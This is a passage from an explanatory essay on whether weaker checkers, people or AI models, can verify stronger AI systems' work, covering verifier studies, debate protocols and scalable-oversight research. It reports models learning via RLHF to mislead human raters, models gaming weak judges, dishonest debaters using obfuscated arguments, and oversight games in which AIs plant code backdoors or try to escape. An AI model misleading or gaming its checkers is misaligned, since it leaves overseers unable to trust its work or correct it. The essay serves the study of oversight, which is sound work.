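He also argues that a producer can choose what to make, while a checker has to handle whatever it is given. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops running, such as a single line that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) describes the same imbalance in the theory of formal languages. Software that analyzes sentences must handle the sentence it is given, while software that writes them may be free to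 pick an easy one.

Another objection is that buyers miss defects they do not know to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth predicts that if he researched almost any object in his house, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, he would find flaws he would have paid to avoid. Since buyers do not notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. More computing power would not solve the problem, because Wentworth cannot write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values.

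Wentworth's main example is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out the window, and warm outdoor air leaks into the home to replace the air it blew out. A second hose avoids this by supplying the machine with outdoor air. Wentworth estimates that the second hose would add at most $20 to a price of $300 to $500, and concludes that people buy the single-hose kind because they don't recognize the problem.

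In 2022 Wentworth tested this by adding a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own air conditioner. He and Christiano had already predicted how much the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Wentworth's central guess was 100%, and Christiano's was 33% to 43%. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that the increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was 13°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, so the measure they had agreed on mostly failed to capture the machine's effect. When Wentworth compared against the room with the machine off, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F. He told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance.

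The episode supports Wentworth's view that a check can easily measure the wrong thing. It is less clear that it shows buyers are making a mistake. One commenter pointed out that the single hose had already made the room comfortable, which was all most buyers wanted. The *Black+Decker BPACT12HWT Air Conditioner Review*, from a product-testing site, says the design trades performance and efficiency for a more compact machine. Shoppers who read the review learn of a drawback they might never have thought to look for. One competent tester can do this for millions of buyers, and a newspaper or watchdog group could do the same for people who deal with an institution.

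Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that hidden flaws in refrigerators do not refute the claim that checking is easier than producing. They would only if creating a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. This is a fair defense of the comparison, but it offers citizens little help. A patients' group that could not run a better Medicare contractor still needs to know whether the existing one wrongly denies care.

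### Sending work back and pointing out flaws

Christiano replies to the halting example that a checker does not have to decide every case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and someone brings you one that measures 6.000001 inches. You can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and cannot tell whether the one you received does, you can send it back. Turing's theorem does not prevent this, because plenty of programs obviously halt.

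A checker that sends back whatever it cannot follow gives up some completeness to protect soundness, because it rejects some good work along with the bad. It also needs the power to refuse work. CMS could reject a contractor's unexplained denials, but a patients' group could only complain about them. The rule also does not help when a checker wrongly believes it understands the work.

For work that looks clear but contains a trick, Christiano relies on somebody else to point out the problem. He grants that finding a security hole in a program is extremely hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to search everywhere. But he thinks that when someone correctly reports a hole, the report is usually easy to confirm, and if doubt remains, the person who found the hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. Christiano looked at results from a contest for code with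 concealed malicious behavior, and judged that laypeople could recognize the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. Leike makes a similar argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding every bug in a large program, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once another AI model has flagged it.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human experts had by then reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of them, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*.

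The same approach works on research papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published, peer-reviewed papers on AI. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The researchers then examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Most of the mistakes were minor. In both cases, specialists confirmed the findings, so the results do not show that an ordinary citizen could have done so.

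### What a search that finds nothing leaves open

Confirming reported flaws does not show that no others remain. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that Anthropic describes as known primarily for its security. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were present the whole time people relied on the methods. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, but this cannot rule out a weakness that nobody has yet been able to find.

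Christiano asked for examples of security holes that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. In response, Christiano suggested looking in areas where the truth eventually comes out, or seeing whether people can construct such examples on purpose.

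Researchers can measure how much a checker misses by planting errors and counting how many it finds. Bianchi and colleagues put 90 errors into altered copies of five papers, and their checker found 60% of them. This checker can help improve a paper, but if it found no errors, that would be poor evidence that the paper had none.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how much a missed flaw matters. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. He expects almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error were punishable by death. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thinks delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

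That standard is reasonable when each failure does limited harm and getting caught brings a heavy penalty. A Medicare contractor that loses its payment whenever a patient wins an appeal has a reason to avoid wrongful denials, even if most patients never appeal. The standard is much less reassuring when one failure could be catastrophic. Mark Xu, who also works on AI safety, objected that Wentworth had gone from claiming that some properties are hard to check to claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to make outsourcing AI safety unsafe if people's survival depends on that property and nobody can check it.

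### Three claims an institution might make

Christiano's examples are mostly claims that something exists or works, such as that a particular line of code has a bug or that a program does a useful job. Wentworth's are mostly claims that there is no hidden defect or no better option. Both can be right about their own examples, and institutions make both kinds of claim.

**"This payment was computed by the published rule."** Suppose the rule pays $500 a month, minus 30 cents for every dollar of income above $200. Someone who earns $900 should receive $500 − 0.3 × $700, or $290, and anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm it. Checking means redoing the sum, as with Wei's 900-digit numbers, so it is hardly easier than calculating the payment in the first place. A weak checker is still good enough, because the original calculation was easy. With access to the income records, a simple program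 could repeat the sum for every recipient and confirm that every payment followed the rule. It could not confirm that the records were accurate or, if the rule required it, judge whether someone had made "reasonable efforts" to find work.

**"This budget is the best available."** This claim covers every possible budget, but outsiders can sometimes check it if they accept the institution's way of scoring budgets. Suppose a town has $10 million to spend and has given a $6 million clinic 60 points, a $5 million road 45 and a $4 million library 34. An AI system proposes the clinic and the library, for 94 points. Outsiders can check this proposal by calculating an upper limit on the score, without comparing every combination of projects. The clinic offers the most points per million dollars, at 10, followed by the road at 9. If the town could fund part of a project, the best plan would be to fund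 the clinic for 60 points and spend the other $4 million on the road for 36. No budget can therefore score more than 96, so the proposal is within about 2% of the best possible. The same calculation works for 40 projects, which have more than a trillion combinations, although the limit is not always this close to the proposal's score.

The calculation does not show whether the clinic deserves 60 points. To decide that, residents would have to spell out what they want, the same difficulty Wentworth faced with his refrigerator. Asking an AI model to write the criteria is also risky. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a standard is judging but writing one is producing, and reports that models asked to list every acceptable answer leave some out without saying so. Even without an agreed score, residents can compare the proposal with last year's budget or a rival's, much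 as they would compare phones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that choosing with an approximate judge of quality raises the expected quality of the result but does not guarantee a correct one. Residents could reasonably conclude that the proposal is better than the alternatives they looked at, but not that it is the best available.

**"Nothing in this plan harms us."** To confirm this, a checker would have to consider every part of the plan and all its effects, and people would have to agree on what counts as harm. Residents can refuse a 4,000-page plan and ask for one they can follow, which leaves fewer places to hide something. But a clear plan, like Wei's diet, can still have unknown effects. A proposal to replace three rural clinics with video appointments is easy to understand, but nobody can tell from reading it how many serious illnesses doctors would miss.

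Residents could also ask other AI systems to search the plan for harms, and could often confirm any that turned up. A search that found nothing would be some reassurance. Suppose residents think there is a 50% chance that the plan contains a serious flaw, and that a checker would find such a flaw 60% of the time, the rate at which Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught planted errors. Ignoring false alarms, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Three such searches would lower it to 6% if each had an independent 60% chance of finding the flaw. But similar AI systems may well overlook the same things, and an institution that knew how they searched could hide the flaw from all of them. The 60% figure would then no longer apply, and residents could not find out the true one.

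## How well do weaker AI models catch the errors of stronger ones?

Weaker AI models catch some of the errors of stronger ones, but the share they catch usually falls as the stronger model improves, because the errors it still makes look more like correct work. In one large comparison, the same checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers to math problems but only 17% of a strong model's. Combining several weak checkers can help if they do not all make the same mistakes. In nearly all of these experiments, no critic or opposing debater points out what the checker has missed.

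### Fifteen models grading one another

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models, which solved 4,444 problems in math, general knowledge and reasoning and then graded one another's solutions. Fourteen were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each checker read a problem and a proposed solution, without seeing the known answer, then reasoned in writing and gave a verdict.

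Most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and nearly all of those from the strongest producers. How often they rejected wrong solutions depended much more on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a newer and more capable one. Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop does not come from the strong model failing on different problems.

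To see what such a drop would mean for an institution, suppose an agency's system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. A checker that accepts 95% of the right decisions and rejects 17% of the wrong ones would flag 62 decisions, of which 45 are false alarms and 17 are real errors. It would miss the other 83 errors. If it rejected 68% of the wrong decisions, it would catch 68 errors with the same number of false alarms.

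Strong models' errors are harder to spot partly because fewer of them involve obvious faults such as self-contradictions. Zhou and colleagues had another model search the solutions for such faults, and it found fewer in those written by stronger models. A strong model that overlooks a case early in a problem tends to reason consistently from there, so the rest of the solution shows no sign of the mistake.

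Checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them. But on hard math problems, their accuracy leveled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and on other hard problems, being a better solver made almost no difference. When a strong model wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. Whichever of the two did the checking, discarding the solutions it rejected raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

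One reason is that the checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections that Zhou and colleagues examined involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A checker that solves the problem itself gets little benefit from checking an answer being easier than producing one.

A good checker can also make a weaker producer more useful. On fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. An institution that used a weaker model might therefore lose little accuracy and make errors that outsiders could catch more easily. However, GPT-4o was stronger than either producer, and a patients' group with a laptop would not have such a checker.

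### Accepting what the checker cannot judge

A large enough capability gap can make a checker's approval misleading. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests a procedure in which a checker challenges a producer's answer, sometimes over many rounds, before deciding whether to accept it. On very hard expert questions, the GPT-5.5 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted were 27.9 percentage points more accurate than the GPT-5.5 answers it didn't accept. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the accepted answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest.

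Haiku had too little information about most of the subjects to seriously challenge the answers, so it accepted them. It challenged answers on subjects it vaguely recognized, where Sonnet was more often right. Paul Christiano advises sending back any work the checker cannot follow. That would have prevented this, but only if Haiku could tell which answers it did not understand.

The same study also shows that the value of a stronger checker depends on how people use its verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, 97.3% of the answers that passed were correct, whether the checker was the small Gemini Flash-Lite or the much stronger GPT-5.5-pro. Among the answers that did not pass, 9.3% were wrong with the weak checker and 20% with the strong one. The stronger checker would therefore not have improved accuracy for someone who used only the approved answers, but it would have roughly doubled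 the rate at which someone searching the rest found errors.

To appeal or sue, a patient has to identify the error, not just know that there is one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested these two abilities separately, using solutions in which experts had marked the errors. GPT-4o was about as good as two other models at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. The best model identified the right flaw in 80% of faulty medical solutions, but in only 40% of a set of arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Human experts scored 26% on those arguments and often disagreed about what the flaw was, so some of the difficulty may lie in the arguments themselves. A weak checker might have similar trouble with a denial that is correct but cites a rule that does not apply.

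### Recognizing a fact

Recognizing a correct fact can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games played around 2013, and it was right half the time. When they proposed a score instead, the model accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people disagreed about a score, one of them was right, and they asked the model about each claim separately, it would accept only the correct claim 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it would accept both or neither.

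Here the producer and the checker are the same model, so the result does not show that a weaker model can check a stronger one. Comparisons of larger and smaller versions of the same models suggest that weaker checkers may miss errors, because the smaller versions kept more of the ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's versions, declined to answer most questions about obscure facts, which was sensible because it could rarely answer them correctly. But it was less cautious when checking somebody else's answer.

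Checkers that rely on memory may also approve outdated information. Davidson and colleagues taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on a different answer. Afterward, the models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they confirmed both the old and the new one. A checker with this weakness could approve a benefit payment calculated at last year's rate. Letting the checker look up the current rule might avoid the problem, though Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

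### Pooling weak checkers

If one weak checker misses too much, a group could run several and combine their verdicts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect checkers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question, and Weaver chose the one that the checkers rated best overall. Its choices were right 87.7% of the time on average across several math and reasoning tests, about 14.5 percentage points more than Llama's first answers. That roughly matches o3-mini, which OpenAI trained specially for reasoning.

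The checkers varied greatly in quality, so Weaver gives more weight to the accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another, using very few known answers. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the answers are correct, each checker is equally good at judging right and wrong answers, and the checkers' errors are independent. Let a checker's edge be twice its accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect checker has an edge of 1. For any two checkers, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their edges.

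Suppose checkers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Subtracting each pair's disagreement rate from its agreement rate gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of A's edge (its accuracy minus its error rate) is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C, again without knowing whether any particular answer was right.

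Weaver had advantages that most outside checkers lack. Its checkers had between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, so many were about as large as the model that produced the answers. It also chose among many answers to the same question, which works only if at least one is correct. A patients' group reviewing a denial letter, by contrast, has to judge whether a single decision is right.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a checker with only 400 million parameters to imitate the pool's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%. A model that small could run on the group's laptop. But somebody with more resources would probably have to run the full pool again to train the checker for each new kind of work.

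### Blind spots that checkers share

Weaver's method of estimating accuracy can go badly wrong when checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose A and B are copies of one model with 70% accuracy, and C is an independent model with 90%. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with C 66% of the time. The calculation above would estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and C's at 66%.

Different models' mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. The paper refines this basic score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement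 and by accounting for how confident each model was.

They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high marks, but a clear link remained for every judge after accounting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

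Choosing a checker from a different company reduces this problem but may not remove it. Goel and colleagues looked at 130 models and found that, among models of similar ability from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They measured this on multiple-choice questions and did not establish why it happens. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in newer models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about stock-market prices correctly, but both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as expected by chance.

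*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes how shared blind spots limit repeated checking. When the residents searched a plan for a serious flaw, three independent searches that found nothing lowered the chance of one from 50% to 6%. If 30% of serious flaws were invisible to every checker the residents could get, and each search found six in seven of the others, a single search would still find 60% of flaws. But three unsuccessful searches would lower the chance of a flaw only to about 23%, and further searches of the same kind would hardly lower it.

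The paper also argues that researchers should measure what share of the producer's own errors a checker misses. The 60% in this example came from errors that researchers planted in published papers. A checker could do well on those and still miss the mistakes that a particular institution's system tends to make.

### A code reviewer as capable as the author

Software companies already use AI to check AI's work on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI runs on every internal pull request, or proposed change to a program. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull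 requests written by people. A change shows that the author found the comment worth acting on, but it doesn't prove that there was a serious bug.

OpenAI also tested how much computation the reviewer needed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation the producer had used. A well-chosen test may be enough to expose a faulty change, even when writing a correct one can require a broad search.

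However, the reviewer and the producer are the same underlying model, so the result shows that checking can take less computation than producing, but not that a less capable model could do the checking. The reviewer's success rate also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code as its budget shrank. The test included only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer had missed.

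*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can catch errors in its own work. On a second pass, it can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts that gave different answers, look up a source, or follow a human-written checklist. Some of these methods would also help a weaker checker. A small model that reads a whole case file without noticing that the therapy notes are missing might notice if asked specifically whether the file contains them.

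Access also mattered at OpenAI, where a GPT-5 reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run the program caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. Similarly, the patients' group might gain more from getting the full medical file than from using a better model to read the denial letter.

OpenAI chose to let some bugs through to avoid annoying programmers with false alarms, since people stop using a tool that wastes their time. In principle, the reviewer should report a possible bug only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. An outside group applying the same rule could accept more false alarms. If a wrongful denial leaves someone in pain for months, it may be well worth reading several sound decisions to find one bad one.

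### Games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player whose opponent is rated 400 points higher has a 1/11 chance of winning, or about 9%.

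Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. If two models' ratings differ by 400 points, people would choose the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. A model that is better in general may not have the same advantage in every task, so the researchers had models of different strengths play four oversight games and estimated separate ratings for each side of each game.

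| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are estimates from lines fitted to the game results, not counts of wins at a gap of 400. They also assume the best possible use of intermediate steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and the whole chain fails if any step does.

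Stronger models were not better at deception in every game. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because they wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker models' working ones. In the math problems, by contrast, stronger models' errors were harder to find. In Wargames, a stronger overseer did better, but a stronger escaping AI did hardly any better. In Mafia, general ability improved detection more than it improved deception.

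Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to an audit, because the overseer inspects finished work that may hide a fault. But many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, whereas a real attacker could spread one across several files. Real auditors also have options the overseer lacked, such as demanding records or interviewing staff. Wargames, a role-play in which a third model decides what happens, is a poor guide to whether a regulator would notice wrongful denials. In every game, the deceptive models had been instructed to deceive. The estimates are evidence that a large gap can defeat oversight in some settings, but not that a regulator would miss 90% of an institution's faults.

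### Producers that learn to satisfy the checker

An institution that must pass checks has a reason to adapt to them, and one way AI companies already train models might lead the models to do the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. The company trains a second model to predict the ratings, then trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain errors, the training may reward answers that contain them.

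Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its errors harder for people to catch. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training made the answers and programs hardly any more correct, but people approved them more often. The share of wrong work that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The trained models invented evidence from the stories and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

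A later partial replication casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original software cut the stories so short that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model that predicted the ratings did not see the stories at all, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not tell whether it was true. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was learning to win approval for wrong answers. They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had a similar but milder fault.

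Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that real people do not have time to check every answer against a long document. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of what well-run training does. They may better show what happens when a checker rewards persuasive explanations without seeing the records. A patients' group that has the denial letter but not the medical file is in that position.

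Other studies have also found that models learn to exploit weak checkers. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to hold realistic conversations, using a judge with 3 billion parameters to score them. The models learned to earn high scores with very long replies, needless questions and repeated lines. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the models found others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model. This could be because Opus was a better judge or because the models had not been trained against it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used school math problems, the answers that exploited the judge were ordinary wrong solutions with no obvious tricks.

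Even without such exploitation, an imperfect checker limits how much a producer's extra effort can achieve. Reddy M and Karmakar simulated a producer that makes many attempts and submits the one its checker rates highest. If the checker's ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality and its errors are random, the producer gets half the improvement that a perfect checker would give, whether it makes ten attempts or 4,096. If the producer can exploit a pattern in the errors, more attempts can make the result worse, as happened in their experiment with short programs.

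This especially affects citizens who rely on free public tools. If a patients' group can download a model to check denial letters, so can the contractor, which could then rewrite each letter until the model approves it. The group could make this harder by keeping some of its test questions private, changing models from time to time, and comparing a random sample of letters with the medical files.

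## Does debate between strong AI systems help a weaker judge?

Debate can help a weaker judge, but usually only when a capable, independent party looks for errors and the judge checks its reports. In a *debate*, two capable systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides between them. The argument for debate starts from a result about computation showing that a laptop can settle a dispute between two data centers. In experiments with people and language models, debate has helped some judges, made no difference to others and made a few worse.

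### How a laptop can referee a trillion steps

Suppose a state agency sets its benefit rates with a program that takes a trillion steps to run. A university with its own data center runs the same program on the same data and gets a different result. A referee with a laptop can't run the whole program but can still find out which result is wrong.

Both parties keep track of the program's state, meaning everything in its memory, as it runs. They send the referee only a short fingerprint of each state, designed so that in practice nobody can find two different states with the same fingerprint. The parties agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for the fingerprint after step 500 billion. If the fingerprints differ, the parties' states diverged in the first half, and if they match, the states diverged in the second. The referee then repeats the process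 on that half.

Forty halvings are enough, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. This leaves the referee with a single step, where the parties agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it. One party supplies the few values the step uses, and the referee checks them against the agreed fingerprint. The referee then runs the step and sees who got it wrong.

The computer scientists Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this procedure, which they call refereed delegation of computation. It gives the right answer whenever at least one party is honest, and the referee does not need to know in advance which one. An honest party also does much less work than in an interactive proof with a single producer, since most of its work is running the program.

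But the honest party must be able to run all trillion steps. If the only other organization with enough computers is a contractor that depends on the agency, the contractor and the agency could report the same false result, and the referee would have no dispute to settle. The procedure also does not check the input data. If the agency had given the program the wrong incomes, both parties would compute the same wrong rates.

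### From computations to arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, extended the idea to arguments in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose one AI system argues that a Medicare denial was right because the patient never tried physical therapy. Its opponent points to therapy notes on page 14 of the file. The first system replies that those notes are about a shoulder, and the opponent quotes a line about the lower back. The judge now has to read one line instead of the whole file.

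Irving and his coauthors proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI. Developers would reward whichever system won, and if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the systems would learn that honesty wins. They also showed that if both debaters played perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the same large class of problems that interactive proofs cover.

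Real debaters do not play perfectly, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest one to exploit this. An *obfuscated argument* splits a false claim into so many parts that even an expert who knows the conclusion is false cannot find the false part. For example, a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Its opponent knows from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a divisor, and for some numbers of this length nobody knows a practical way to find one. If the opponent challenges one of the ten claims at random, it will probably pick a true one and lose. The judge could run the quick test too in this case, but there is no such test for a 4,000-page plan for rural clinics.

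*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a procedure that avoids part of this problem. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, so it does not have to name the false part. The prover then picks a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that part. In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while holding that one of them is false. A prover that does not know where the divisor lies cannot show that any of these figures is wrong.

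Under this procedure, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The guarantee holds only if small changes in the probabilities of an argument's steps do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Many careful arguments fail that condition. For example, if a conclusion needs 100 independent steps to be true, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). There is also little evidence yet that the theory carries over to real models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long texts. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

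All of these procedures end with the judge answering a small question, so they also depend on the judge getting it right. A low average error rate isn't enough, because the debaters influence which question the judge gets. If the referee's laptop mishandled one rare kind of division, a dishonest party could put its false step in a division of that kind. Researchers call this *judge hacking*. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. It proposes designing the debate so that a true claim would survive even if one debater could alter some of the judge's answers. Voudouris, Witte and Akata called in 2026 for more work on the problem and suggested that diverse juries might reduce it.

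### Debaters who have read what the judge has not

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single capable system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. In this study, both human and model judges answered correctly more often with debate than with consultancy. When the consultant was stronger, judges agreed with it more often and were right less often.

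Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested weak model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. This fits the estimate by Engels and colleagues that debate's success rate is barely above 50% when the capability gap is large. The early success probably came partly from debaters quoting evidence the judge had never seen.

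Outsiders who check institutions often lack information that a debater could have. For example, a patients' group that cannot see the medical file would learn a lot from a debater who can. But someone has to give the debater the file, and the judge has to be able to confirm that the quotations from it are real.

### When one good critic is enough

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that had all the information but were less able than the models they judged. A strong model, the *producer*, wrote an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, looked for flaws in the answer and reported them to the judge, but could also agree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the producer defending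 its own answer.

The researchers scored the judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores. This measure, called macro-F1, penalizes a judge that approves everything. If 60% of the answers were right, such a judge would be accurate 60% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100.

| Producer and critic | Judge | Task | Producer solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
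|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

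Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. They approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rounds of argument, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique also takes much less compute than a debate.

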